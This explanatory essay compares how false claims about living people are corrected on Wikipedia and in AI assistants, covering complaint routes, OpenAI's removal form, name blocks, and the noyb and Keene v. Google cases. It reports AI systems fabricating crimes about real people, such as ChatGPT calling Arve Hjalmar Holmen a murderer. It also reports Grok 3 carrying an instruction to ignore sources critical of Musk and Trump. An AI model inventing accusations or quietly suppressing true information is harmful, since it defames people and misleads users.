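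Retracted papers should be among the easiest outdated sources to find, since journals announce retractions and a public database lists them. Nothing similar seems to exist for news reports about people. If prosecutors investigate Roe and later drop the case, no bot flags the newspaper article about the investigation. An editor watching her biography might notice the news and update it, but otherwise the biography could describe her as a suspect for years.

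None of these studies measures how quickly editors correct false claims about living people. Tran and colleagues counted bad edits of every sort, Magnus tested false claims about dead philosophers, and the other two studies examined hoax articles and scientific papers. A direct test would be hard to justify because the researcher would have to publish falsehoods that could hurt living people.

Editors may be better at catching false claims about living people, since the rules are stricter and subjects sometimes read their own articles, but they still miss some. Quillette's *Cognitive Distortions* (2022) describes a fabricated quotation in the Wikipedia biography of the psychologist Linda Gottfredson that compared some of her views to Nazism. By its author's account, the quotation stayed up for nearly two years, and a book on extremism repeated it in 2018.

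### Checking an assistant's draft

German Wikipedia saves effort by reviewing only the edits of people it doesn't yet trust. An assistant's answers all come from the same system, so a company would have to use their content to decide which ones to check. For example, it could check every draft that links a named person to a crime.

A program would split the draft answer into claims and pick out those about real people. For each one, a second model would search the retrieved pages for a passage that supports the claim and is about the right person. If it found none, the system would remove the claim or have the first model rewrite the answer. This is the closest equivalent to pre-publication review, but it has to finish in seconds because the user is waiting. Assistants often display an answer while the model is still writing it, and a full check would mean holding that text back.

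Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler check, in which a model abstains if its two answers to the same question disagree. For every 100 questions, the check prevented about 19 wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro but also blocked about 10 right ones.

Whether the check is worth the lost answers depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right answer does good, the check benefits Gemini 3 Pro when 19L is greater than 10, or when L is above about 0.53. The break-even point is lower for the other three models. A false accusation of bribery does far more harm than these thresholds require, so the check would be worthwhile in that case, though writing a second answer roughly doubles the computation.

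A second model may not be an independent reviewer. If it learned from much of the same text as the first, it could make the same mistaken link between a court reporter and the crimes he covered, and approve the false accusation. A second model can still be useful, since models do find errors that careful people have missed. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) accepted at least one of ChatGPT's corrections in 28 of 31 articles. But he judged each correction himself, and nobody does that when a model automatically checks a live answer.

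Checking a claim against retrieved text provides outside evidence, but the system may have retrieved nothing relevant. The company has to decide what the system does with the claim in that case. Wikipedia's burden of proof suggests dropping it if it is damaging and keeping it if it is harmless.

### Tests before release and samples afterwards

A company can test a new model before anyone uses it, which Wikipedia can't do because its articles change all the time. The company can ask the model the same questions about people after each update and check whether the error rate has risen. It could also adapt Magnus's method to its draft checker by inserting false claims into accurate drafts and counting how many the checker catches. Nobody outside the company would read these drafts, so the test could include living people without spreading falsehoods about them.

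Testing with invented people would be simpler, because any biographical detail the model supplied would be a fabrication. But the results would probably look better than they should, since models decline to answer more readily about made-up subjects than about obscure real ones. Tests also can't anticipate every question, and an assistant that uses retrieval may find a new false page the day after the assistant is released.

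To catch what the tests miss, a company can examine a sample of real conversations, much as patrollers go through recent changes. Suppose it examines a random fraction s of them, and k conversations contain a false claim about Roe. The chance that the sample includes at least one of these is

1 − (1 − s)^k.

If a company examines one in a thousand conversations at random, it has about a 63% chance of seeing a false claim that appears in 1,000 conversations, but only about a 1% chance of seeing one that appears in ten. Random sampling therefore works much better for celebrities, who come up in more conversations, than for low-profile people. The reviewer also has to recognize that the claim is false.

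A program could improve the odds of catching a false claim by selecting for review answers that accuse a named person of something. But this would mean closer scrutiny of conversations that users may consider private, such as a tenant's account of a quarrel with a landlord. The review would also come too late for a user who had already read the answer.

### Why an assistant has no watchlist

A watchlist works because an article stays the same until someone edits it, and the software publicly records every edit. An assistant gives each answer about Roe to one user, so her colleagues and critics have no public record to monitor.

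That user is also unlikely to notice a mistake. Some readers of an article already know the subject, whereas someone who asks an assistant about Roe usually asks because they don't know the answer. And no one else can come across the error by chance, as the editor who repaired the Hume article did.

Roe could ask the assistant about herself every week, but a neighbor might still get a different answer. The company could keep a list of people and, after every update, ask the assistant many questions about each of them to look for new accusations. Someone would first have to put Roe on the list, and a low-profile person has little reason to ask for that before anything has gone wrong. The company would also have to keep a file of verified facts on each person, and some people would rather risk an error than have such a file exist.

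## How a person can get a Wikipedia article about them corrected

Suppose a false claim that Maria Roe took a bribe gets past Wikipedia's filters and patrollers, and Roe is the first to recognize it as false. She can edit the article, write on its talk page, post on a public noticeboard, email the volunteer response team, ask for suppression or contact the Wikimedia Foundation. Volunteers decide the outcome of the first five options, and often of requests to the Foundation too.

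### Editing the article herself

Roe can open the article and delete the claim. Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy allows subjects to fix very obvious errors and remove claims that have a poor source or none. Anyone who wants to restore the claim then has the burden of proof. Wikipedia otherwise discourages people from editing articles about themselves because, as SAN's *Should Anna Delvey be allowed to edit her own Wikipedia page?* explains, they may unintentionally play down controversies or remove accurate criticism.

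Someone who has just discovered a false accusation in an article about her may delete half of it without logging in, which looks like vandalism to a patroller. The policy therefore tells editors to consider that the person might be the subject, and to invite her to explain the problem. This leniency dates from December 2005, when the Arbitration Committee adopted the principle by six votes to none, with one abstention. The committee reasoned that people who find something wrong or strongly negative about themselves are tempted to step in, sometimes losing dignity in the process, and that editors should forgive this as a newcomer's mistake.

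The leniency affects how editors treat Roe, but not what the article may contain. If she deletes a well-sourced paragraph about a failed housing project, an editor can politely put it back. The instruction also depends on a volunteer guessing who she is. An automatic filter that rejects large deletions can't do this, and a volunteer may guess wrong, because a supporter or hired publicist can also delete text without logging in.

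### The talk page and the noticeboard

If the claim comes back, or if the error isn't obvious, Roe can explain the problem on the article's talk page. The editors who read her message decide what to do, mainly by checking it against reliable sources. She can also put a request for help on her own user talk page. No particular person has to answer. Svensson Glad (2026) writes in *The inbox behind Wikipedia* that too few editors watch talk pages and that newcomers find them confusing. He is a member of the volunteer response team, so he hears from people who have given up on talk pages.

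In 2012 the researcher Marcia DiStaso surveyed 1,284 public relations workers. Among those who had tried to get errors corrected through talk pages, 40% had waited days for a response, 12% had waited weeks, and 24% had never received one. The survey covered articles about companies and clients, and it relied on respondents' memories. Editors may be warier of a publicist than of a woman who objects to a false accusation. But a little-known council member's talk page probably has fewer readers than a large company's.

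A response can also make the article worse from the subject's point of view. In The Signpost's *Self deletion* (2006), one contributor complained that editors usually respond to complaints about dubious articles by adding more "pro/con" and "he said/she said". If Roe disputes the bribery claim, an editor might add her denial even though the accusation doesn't belong in the article and should be deleted.

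Roe can get a second opinion on the Wikipedia page *Biographies of living persons/Noticeboard*, where editors who haven't worked on the article apply the living-persons policy to it. They expect people to try the talk page first, and they ask complainants to link to a damaging passage rather than copy it, so that the complaint doesn't spread the claim.

On November 28, 2025, an unregistered user complained there about the biography of Ann Simonton. According to one paragraph, she had made a false statement about crime figures in a radio interview. The user pointed out that the paragraph compared her remarks about rape and sexual assault with figures for violent crime and property theft. An editor checked the sources, found that they supported what she had actually said, and removed the paragraph. The accusation seemed to be the original analysis of whoever had added it. The user needed no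 account, lawyer or proof of identity, though making such a specific complaint surely helped.

Editors also use the noticeboard to deal with errors that a subject would have trouble tracing. That same week, they discussed a biography whose summary box took its contents automatically from Wikidata, including a birth date that had no citation in the article. Anyone who opened the article to correct the date might not have found it in the text. An editor replaced the box with an ordinary one.

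If nobody takes up her complaint, a bot eventually moves it to an archive. Roe can post again, ask for a wider discussion or report an editor's conduct to administrators. All of this happens in public, and she may have to argue under her own name with people who use pseudonyms.

Anna Delvey, whose impersonation of a German heiress inspired a Netflix series, objected to this imbalance in 2026. She wanted to remove content from her article, and complained that editors would not respond to her paragraphs about her moral integrity or let her edit the article. She argued that editors with power over living people should have to verify their identities. According to SAN, Wikipedia strongly discourages editors from using their real names because it can expose them to harassment. Verification might deter some people with grudges, but it would also deter volunteers who write accurately about dangerous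 or litigious people. The editor D.F. Lovett, answering a different part of such complaints, said that people mistake Wikipedia for a centrally controlled company, and that no article should express exactly one person's opinion.

### Email to the response team

Roe can avoid a public argument by emailing Wikipedia's volunteer response team. Under Wikipedia's policy on the team, it refers most ordinary editorial questions back to the public pages, but may help more actively with defamation, privacy and requests from subjects. A volunteer who agrees with Roe can edit the article, but has no more power than any other editor to keep the change in place. The team does ask other editors to contact the volunteer before undoing the change, because the volunteer may know something confidential.

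Confidentiality protects Roe but can weaken her case. If she sends the volunteer a private document that disproves the claim, the volunteer can't show it to the editors who need convincing. Each reply also includes a disclaimer that it is not official Foundation correspondence, although Svensson Glad notes that an email from a Wikipedia address feels official to most people.

The fullest figures on the team's work date from 2014. In their *Annual Report* (2015), Wikimedia's OTRS administrators, who ran the team's email system, counted about 22,000 English-language cases for that year. At the end of the year, 218 people had access to them. Half of the cases received a first reply within four and a half hours, and 77% within a day. These replies came far faster than the talk-page responses in DiStaso's survey, but a first reply can simply direct the sender to the talk page, and the reply times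 exclude unanswered messages.

Svensson Glad reports that by January 2026, volunteers were replying to hundreds of English-language emails every week. Privacy requests from the subjects of articles and complaints about political bias had both increased over the previous year. He writes that senders are very rarely satisfied with the outcome, but many people write to vent or to demand that an article take their side, so their dissatisfaction doesn't mean that the volunteers usually give the wrong answer. Nobody seems to have published how often an email leads to a correction.

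Roe can write again if she gets a poor answer, or complain to the administrators who run the system, but nobody systematically reviews the replies. In a comment below the article, the editor Andy Mabbett wrote that he had spent six years asking who oversees the team. Svensson Glad replied that no outside body seems to supervise its ordinary work and that its criteria for choosing volunteers aren't public. Unlike other Wikipedia decisions, the team's decisions mostly leave no public record for a dissatisfied subject to consult.

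### Personal details and suppression

If the article contains Roe's phone number or a potentially libelous statement, she can ask the volunteers who handle suppression to hide it from the page's history. They decide whether the material is private or harmful enough to hide, so embarrassment alone wouldn't qualify. The living-persons policy advises anyone who finds such details to delete them before making the request, using a bland edit summary that doesn't mention it. A dramatic summary could attract the attention the person wants to avoid.

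A narrow request about a personal detail may succeed even if a broader one has failed. The Wikipedian's *Public Lives* describes Jim Hawkins, a British radio presenter who had spent five years trying to get the article about him deleted. He and the volunteers grew more hostile to each other. Editors repeatedly added and removed his exact birth date, until someone made an official request on his behalf and the date was permanently removed. Wikipedia had a rule covering his birth date, but none that let him veto the article.

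### Asking for the whole article to go

Roe may prefer to have no article at all. Editors then debate its deletion in public, and an administrator judges whether they have reached a rough consensus. The main test is whether reliable sources have covered her enough to justify an article. If the editors can't agree, the administrator normally keeps the article.

Her wishes can change that default. If Roe is relatively unknown and has asked for deletion, and the debate produces no rough consensus, the administrator may delete the article but doesn't have to. Her request doesn't override a clear agreement among editors to keep it. Under a related provision, an administrator may delete a poorly sourced article about an unknown person if nobody in the discussion objects.

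The Signpost's *BLP deletion rules discussed amidst controversial AFD* (2008) describes the debate over SlimVirgin's broader proposal to delete by default, whether or not the subject had asked. The proposal attracted more than 300 comments in 48 hours, about 70% of them in favor. Kat Walsh argued that changing the default was a small step, since editors could still agree to keep any article, and that they needed to consider their effect on people who are barely public. JoshuaZ objected that many deletions would protect nobody, because the subjects had no complaint. That objection doesn't apply to the present rule, which requires a request from the subject.

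During the same week, editors debated the article on Giovanni di Stefano, known for his involvement in famous criminal cases. He wanted it deleted and had threatened legal action. The editor who proposed deletion argued that Wikipedia should stop hurting people when an article affects them badly. Another, Aecis, replied that the information came from very reliable sources and that di Stefano should take up any errors with the people behind those sources. About 85% of participants wanted to keep the article, a consensus clear enough that neither the broad proposal nor the present rule would have helped him.

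If editors decide to keep the article on Roe, she can ask for a review of that decision or go back to disputing individual claims. When a deletion debate includes sensitive details about someone, editors can blank the discussion page afterwards so that it doesn't cause further embarrassment.

### What the Foundation's figures measure

A subject who is dissatisfied with how the volunteers handled a complaint can write to the Wikimedia Foundation, but the Foundation often sends the complaint back to them. Svensson Glad writes that a few times a month, Foundation staff forward emails from subjects to the response team and ask whether the volunteer community wants to act. The Foundation doesn't override the community's decision if it sees no legal problem and the text complies with Wikipedia's policies. If the Foundation refuses to intervene, the subject's remaining option is to go to court.

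The Wikimedia Foundation received 664 requests to alter or remove content in 2024, not counting copyright complaints, and granted four, or about 0.6%, according to *The Internet Still Works* (Mullin, 2026), an interview with the Foundation's lawyer Jacob Rogers. In the second half of that year, the Foundation granted three of 314 requests. English Wikipedia accounted for 113 of those requests and one of the three removals. Wikimedia Foundation (2026) reports 532 requests for July to December 2025, nearly 70% more than in the same months of 2024. Ten years earlier, The Signpost published a half-year total of 220, none of them granted.

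These numbers are a poor measure of how often volunteers correct articles. If an editor deletes the claim about Roe an hour after she posts on the noticeboard, the Foundation never receives her complaint, so its totals don't include it. Volunteers have already turned down many of the people who do write to the Foundation. Rogers describes people who send the legal department an angry letter after other editors reverse their edits.

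The totals also mix different kinds of requests. In the second half of 2024, 37 came from government bodies or politicians, and ten concerned websites that the Foundation doesn't run. When someone invokes a legal right to have personal information erased from an article, Wikimedia Foundation staff first direct them to experienced volunteers. If those volunteers fix the problem, the Foundation presumably doesn't count the request as granted. Still, the figures show that the Foundation almost never overrules its volunteers, so a letter to its lawyers is unlikely to achieve much without a court order or a clear legal problem.

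### Whitewashing, extortion and grudges

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, so Roe can remove a false accusation, but people with something to hide can also remove accurate ones. *Election cycles come and go, and Wikimedia Foundation achieves record revenue* (Oltrepier, Bri and Kolbe, 2025), an issue of the volunteers' newspaper, includes a detailed account of how Jeffrey Epstein and the people he hired tried to clean up his article.

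In July 2007, an anonymous user removed the criminal charge against Epstein and its source from his Wikipedia article, and added compliments. Epstein's emails with reputation managers, who try to improve what appears about a client online, begin in 2010. One of them, Al Seckel, told him that December, "Your wiki entry now is pretty tame". Seckel wrote that his team had replaced Epstein's mugshot with another photograph and moved the damaging material toward the bottom. The team also promoted pages about other people named Jeffrey Epstein in search results to make reports of his crimes harder to find.

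Seckel was defending his bill and had reason to exaggerate. Epstein complained that nobody had told him about a fee of $10,000 a month. An expert in search rankings later said that such work should have cost $100,000 to start, plus more than $10,000 a month. Volunteers kept restoring the sourced facts, but the campaign still had some success for about a decade. The living-persons policy gave Epstein's helpers no right to remove well-sourced material, but somebody had to notice and undo each removal, and the helpers were paid to keep going.

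Wikipedia allows paid editing if the editor discloses the payment. Oltrepier and colleagues summarize a Law.com investigation that found some large law firms used consultants who followed the disclosure rules, while others paid for undisclosed edits or removed controversies. Bans don't necessarily end disputes over paid editing. In August 2025, editors were debating whether to readmit an account that the community had banned in 2012 and linked to Wiki-PR, a company that sold Wikipedia editing to clients.

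In 2015 volunteers uncovered a scheme that made money from article subjects who didn't know how Wikipedia works. Its operators looked for rejected drafts about small businesses and minor celebrities, then offered to get them published for a fee. Some posed as established editors. Once a subject had paid, the operators might demand a monthly payment to protect the article from deletion. Nobody on Wikipedia can legitimately sell that protection, but a musician with one short article has little reason to know this. English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts and deleted 210 articles.

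People also use biographies to pursue grudges. The rule against editing the biography of someone you are in a dispute with is hard to enforce, because editors usually can't see who is behind an account. In one noticeboard thread from November 2025, an editor complained that several new accounts had edited only one man's biography, and only to insert a passage about an unresolved police investigation. Someone on the other side accused the complainant of protecting the man, and both sides cited the same policy. A volunteer arriving then could have been looking at a smear, a cover-up or a sincere disagreement about the rules.

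### The DePaço case

The businessman Caesar DePaço took his complaint about Wikipedia to the Portuguese courts. *Court order snips out part of Wikipedia article* (JPxG, Bri and Soni, 2025) reports that a court ordered the Foundation to remove four categories of content from the article about him and to hand over limited data about eight editors who had added it. The Foundation later said this meant the editors' email and internet addresses. On August 4, 2025, it removed the content and hid versions of the article from January 2021 to April 2025. It left the rest of the article in place and appealed to the European Court of Human Rights.

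DePaço in effect claimed a legal right to the removal and to information about the people responsible, and the court agreed with him at least that far. Letting a court decide such cases generally has two advantages. On Wikipedia, volunteers from the same community that wrote the article rule on complaints, and a subject who thinks they are all mistaken has no independent judge to turn to. A court can also hear unpublished evidence, which Wikipedia's editors would have to ignore.

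The Foundation wants its volunteers to make these decisions, and to be able to do so anonymously. Rogers told Mullin that pseudonyms matter because writing about history and culture can get people into trouble with governments, religions and political movements. An editor who learns that the subject of an article can obtain an editor's email address through a lawsuit may avoid writing about wealthy people, even when the sources are excellent.

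Editors disagreed about what to do with the remaining article. Pppery thought Wikipedia shouldn't have an article on someone it can't cover neutrally, and blanked it. Barkeep49 preferred to keep it under a prominent notice that a legal order had excluded some information. Another editor soon nominated the article for deletion, and within days the discussion ran to more than 170,000 characters, by JPxG and colleagues' count. Without a notice, readers could mistake a censored biography for a complete one. Deleting the article would remove more information than the court had ordered.

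### Who can make use of these routes

The free routes work best when a complaint matches a written rule. An unsourced accusation, a home address or an exact birth date gives a volunteer a clear reason to act, and Roe doesn't have to be famous or persuasive. The rule on split deletion debates applies only to relatively unknown people. Public figures have other advantages, since more editors read their articles and notice errors.

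Paid help mostly adds persistence. An ordinary person may check her article once a month, while a reputation firm can watch it every day, reverse unwelcome edits and fill the web with favorable pages. Firms that follow the rules can also find good sources and write a clear request, but Roe could do that herself if she had the time. Lawyers help most when they can take a case to judgment, as DePaço's did. Very few private people can afford that, especially against a foundation that has expanded its legal team to defend its editors.

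An ordinary person is in the weakest position when the article accurately reports a newspaper's mistake. The person's word or a private document usually won't outweigh the published report. Wikipedia's editors may drop the allegation if no other newspaper has reported it. Otherwise, the person will probably have to persuade the newspaper to publish a correction before the editors will change the article.

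## How a person can get an assistant to stop repeating a false claim

If Wikipedia's article on Maria Roe falsely says she took a bribe, she can delete the sentence herself. She can't edit what an assistant tells her neighbor, so she has to persuade the company that runs it to change what the system will write in future, and the company may not have a reliable way to do that.

### Asking the company

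OpenAI accepts requests from people who don't have a ChatGPT account. According to its help page *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, Roe can use the company's privacy portal to request the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's responses. The form asks for the details that appear in the responses, links to the chats, precise reasons for removal, proof of identity and a contact email address.

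Roe may find it hard to supply the links. The false answer is in her neighbor's ChatGPT account, so she needs the neighbor to share the chat, or she has to get ChatGPT to repeat the claim to her. By contrast, the anonymous user who complained on Wikipedia's noticeboard about Ann Simonton's biography only had to point to a public paragraph, and didn't have to prove who they were.

OpenAI decides each request by weighing the person's privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. It considers whether the person has a public role, how old and sensitive the information is, what harm it might do, and, for an accusation of crime, whether it reflects how the case ended. Wikipedia's editors weigh many of the same things, but they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a claim, while OpenAI expects Roe to explain why the claim is wrong and send reliable evidence. OpenAI says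 it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". A court decision in her favor would help, but if the assistant invented the bribe, there was no case for a court to decide.

The help page gives no deadline and describes no appeal within the company. It refers dissatisfied people to their data-protection authority. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI will consider corrections based on the law and "the technical capabilities of our models", so it doesn't promise that it can make them. The policy also excludes content that OpenAI processes for business customers, so if the neighbor was using another company's product built on an OpenAI model, Roe may have to start with that company.

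The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds some of the missing guarantees for people in the European Union. It covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and xAI when they handle those people's personal data. A company must normally respond to a request within one month, but can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell the person that they can complain to a regulator or go to court.

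Under the regulation's accuracy principle, a company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. A person can also demand a correction under the right to rectification and, in certain circumstances, deletion under the right to erasure, though freedom of expression can outweigh the latter. These rights assume that a company can find the false statement and change it, as it could with a wrong address in a customer database.

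### What the company can change

If the assistant took the bribery claim from a false web page, Roe can ask the site to correct the page. That may be enough, because the assistant will retrieve the new version next time unless it finds a copy of the old one elsewhere. A correction won't help if the model made up the claim or misread its source.

The company could instead add an instruction not to accuse Roe of bribery to the text the model receives before each conversation. This is quick and needs no training, but the model may not always follow the instruction. A list covering thousands of people would also be too long to include every time, and anyone who extracted it would have a collection of damaging falsehoods. It would be better to add Roe's correction only when her name comes up, though the system would then have to recognize which Maria Roe the user meant.

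Instructions are also easy to misuse. In early 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to Pascal's newsletter article *Large language models demonstrably withhold, soften, or suppress true information*, which Anthropic's Claude wrote. xAI blamed a single employee and removed the instruction.

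After the model writes an answer, a filter compares it with a list of forbidden claims and removes any that match. If the filter looks for the words "Roe took a bribe", it will miss "the developer paid Roe for her vote" and the same accusation in Spanish. A second language model could compare meanings instead, but it might also remove a sentence explaining that the accusation is false.

The company can change the model itself by training it further on correct answers about Roe, or on examples in which it declines to accuse her. The new behavior may not carry over to questions phrased very differently, and the company would have to repeat the training, or at least test the behavior again, for each new model. Retraining from the beginning without any documents that mention Roe would be extremely expensive, and the model might invent even more about her because it would have no accurate documents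 to learn from.

Researchers have also tried unlearning, which means adjusting a trained model's internal numbers so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain text. Pascal's article describes true unlearning as an unsolved problem, which is why companies usually install filters instead. An invented accusation is even harder to remove because no training document contains it. The company would have to weaken the connection between Roe's name and bribery without affecting the model's other information about her, the council or other people's bribes.

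### The names ChatGPT wouldn't write

In late 2024 users discovered that ChatGPT would not write certain names. Pascal lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. ChatGPT could write "David" and "Mayer" separately but failed when a user asked it to combine them, which suggests that a simple filter was blocking the full name.

Some of the six had an obvious reason to object to what ChatGPT wrote about them. It had written that Hood, the Australian mayor, took part in the bribery he had in fact exposed. It had also written, falsely, that Turley, a law professor, had committed sexual harassment, and cited a *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. Scorza was a member of Italy's data-protection authority. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell which names it had blocked in response to a complaint. OpenAI soon lifted the block on David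 Mayer and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake.

A name block is the most dependable way to stop a false claim, because it prevents the system from producing the person's name at all. But it also blocks true statements that name the person. A user who asked who had exposed the bribery scandal could no longer get Hood's name, even though the true answer reflected well on him.

The block applied to everyone who shared a name on the list. A teacher with a student named David Mayer might be unable to get help with the class list. If a recruiter asked ChatGPT to compare job applicants, the answer could stop when it reached one named Jonathan Turley, and the recruiter might leave him out. The people who shared these names had not complained about anything, and no one had told them their names were on a list. Someone could also put a blocked name on a web page to prevent ChatGPT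 from summarizing it.

OpenAI's current form lets a person ask the company to remove a particular detail, such as a phone number or web address, so a complaint doesn't have to lead to a block on the person's full name. The company doesn't explain on its help page which technical method it uses or how it protects other people with the same name.

### noyb's complaints in Europe

Two complaints by noyb, a privacy organization based in Vienna, center on whether a company can correct a model at all. noyb filed the first in Austria on April 29, 2024, on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong (Reuters, *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint*, 2024). OpenAI answered that it couldn't correct the date and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

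The second complaint is about a far more damaging error. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. In the answer quoted by noyb (2025), ChatGPT said he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, who were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It said he had also tried to kill his third son and was sentenced to 21 years in prison. Nobody had ever accused Holmen of a crime. But he does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap between the sons in the story was close to the real one. Those details would have made it hard for him to persuade a neighbor that ChatGPT meant another man.

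Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a template reply. On March 20, 2025, noyb took his case to Norway's data-protection authority. The group asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and "fine-tune" the model to produce accurate results about him. It also asked the authority to limit OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

By then OpenAI had given ChatGPT access to web search, and ChatGPT no longer told the story when someone asked about Holmen. noyb attributed the change to search. That solved much of the immediate problem, but it doesn't show that OpenAI corrected the underlying model, which might still produce something similar without search. The original conversation also still existed when noyb filed the complaint.

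noyb argues that OpenAI has in effect admitted it can't comply with the accuracy principle, because it warns users that its output may not accurately reflect real people. OpenAI could reply that the law requires every reasonable step and not perfection. Even so, a template reply to a man whom ChatGPT has called a murderer is hard to describe as every reasonable step.

The law also may not apply to every fabrication. In their October 2026 article *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks say they think an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data or not depending on whether it appears factual or fictional. By that test, a short story that a user requested might fall outside the law. The answer about Holmen probably wouldn't, because he had asked a factual question and the reply read like a news summary.

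Neither complaint has produced a decision. The Austrian authority tried to settle the first one, then concluded in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for it. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025, and noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending late that year. noyb tried to keep Holmen's case in Norway, arguing that OpenAI makes its decisions in the United States and uses its Irish office mainly for sales, but the Irish regulator took over. In late November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb listed the case as pending, with no new entry since June 2025.

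Other European action against OpenAI has produced few formal rulings. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that on March 18, 2026, a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on the company. The fine had been the only final decision by a European data-protection authority about ChatGPT's launch period, and it mainly concerned training data, transparency and the protection of children. The court's reasons were not yet public, and the regulator could still appeal.

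Regulators have had more success with pressure. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. But these changes applied to everyone. The regulator that demanded them could also close off a national market, and Holmen has no comparable leverage while he waits.

ChatGPT also became subject to stricter obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act in August 2026, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). That law gives people a right to an explanation and an internal appeal when an online platform makes a decision about material users have posted. It may not help someone like Holmen, whose complaint is about text the model wrote.

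### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit in Illinois concerns what happens after a company has been told about an error. Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy in 1997 and was sentenced to ten years. He agreed to gather evidence in prison against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer, in exchange for a pardon. A court later convicted Hall, and Keene's conviction was expunged. His memoir about the experience became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

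In Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes the court's account of the allegations. Between May 24 and June 27, 2025, Keene alleges, at least four of Google's AI Overviews made false statements about him:

- He was serving life without parole for multiple convictions.
- He was serving life without parole for murdering three women.
- He had been convicted of drug trafficking.
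- He was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina.

The first three allegedly appeared when someone searched for Keene's net worth, and the fourth when someone searched whether he was still alive. All four cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements. If that is right, Keene could not have solved the problem through Wikipedia, because the page had nothing to correct.

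Keene says he notified Google twice in the last week of May 2025 and once after June 27. By his account, Google apologized each time and blamed an error by its AI. He also says that relatives, friends and acquaintances saw the first two statements.

Google asked the court to dismiss the case. Law360's *Google* (2026) describes a January brief in which the company argued that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts, and that users could easily check the linked article.

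On September 14, 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let the case go ahead on the first, second and fourth statements, but not on the claim about drug trafficking, perhaps because it was close to what Keene had pleaded guilty to. At this stage, a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Durkin did not find that Google had defamed Keene, or even that the overviews had appeared as Keene described.

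Keene's lawyer had run test searches that showed no disclaimer, and Durkin left that dispute for later. He rejected the argument about the link more firmly. He reasoned that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants facts and has no cause to read the source unless something in the summary looks wrong. A citation makes the summary more convincing because it suggests that the facts come from the cited page, so a citation that doesn't support the claim can discourage readers from checking it.

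Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarizes the amended complaint Keene filed on October 14, 2026. He alleges that on June 15, 2026, almost a year after his third notice, an AI Overview again stated that he was serving life without parole in Butner. Other Overviews allegedly called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" in July and a "former drug-dealing kingpin" on September 27. On September 28, another allegedly said his ten-year sentence was for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. Keene says he has never sold guns or faced a weapons charge.

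If these allegations are accurate, there were two different failures. The claim about Butner came back in nearly the same words, so a filter should have been able to catch it. The later claims added false details to a real conviction, so a filter for "life sentence" would have missed them. To catch those, Google would have needed to check each new summary against the sources.

Keene argues that Google failed to take reasonable steps over seventeen months and therefore acted with reckless disregard for the truth. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and apparently at least $250 million later, without explaining the difference. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

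### Volokh's proposal and the risk of erasing the truth

Under Volokh's proposal, often called notice-and-block, a person tells the company that its model is producing a specific false and damaging claim, and the company must then take reasonable steps to stop it. Nobody can check in advance everything a model might write, so the company's duty begins when it is told. Probably no employee at Google knew what AI Overviews were showing people about Keene before he complained, but if his account is right, at least one knew afterwards.

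American law gives such a notice some force. In Reason (2025), Volokh discusses Robert Starbuck's suit, which alleges that Google kept publishing falsehoods about him after its executives and lawyers knew of them. Volokh thinks this might show "actual malice", meaning the company knew the statements were false or was reckless about whether they were. In July 2026, a Delaware Superior Court judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). In Germany, a Munich court has ordered Google to stop spreading certain false claims in AI Overviews, though Security Management reports that Google plans to appeal.

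The main objection is that powerful people would use notices to erase true claims. A company has good reason to give in to them. Suppose it expects to pay D dollars if it keeps a claim that turns out to be false, and that being able to make the claim is worth v dollars to it. If q is the probability that the claim is false, blocking is cheaper whenever

q × D > v.

With D at $100,000 and v at $10, the company would block any claim that had more than a one in 10,000 chance of being false. Almost any letter from a lawyer would be enough to get a claim blocked. The person who loses a true answer usually can't sue, so nothing in the company's calculation counts against blocking.

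Reputation managers like those who worked for Jeffrey Epstein could find it easier to remove damaging facts from an assistant's answers than from Wikipedia. Wikipedia's volunteers could see the edits Epstein's helpers made and restore the sourced facts, but nobody outside an AI company sees which claims it has blocked. Pascal points to banks, which now use language models to search for negative news about their customers. A rich customer who got a claim blocked could pass such a check, and the bank would not know that anything was missing.

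The objection is strongest against a system that blocks any claim a person disputes, and much weaker if the company first has to look for evidence. In Keene's case, anyone could have opened the Wikipedia page linked from the overviews and seen within minutes whether it mentioned a life sentence.

### What a working complaint system would need

Wikipedia's complaint routes depend on features such as a page history and a public place to argue, and a company that runs an AI assistant would have to build substitutes for them.

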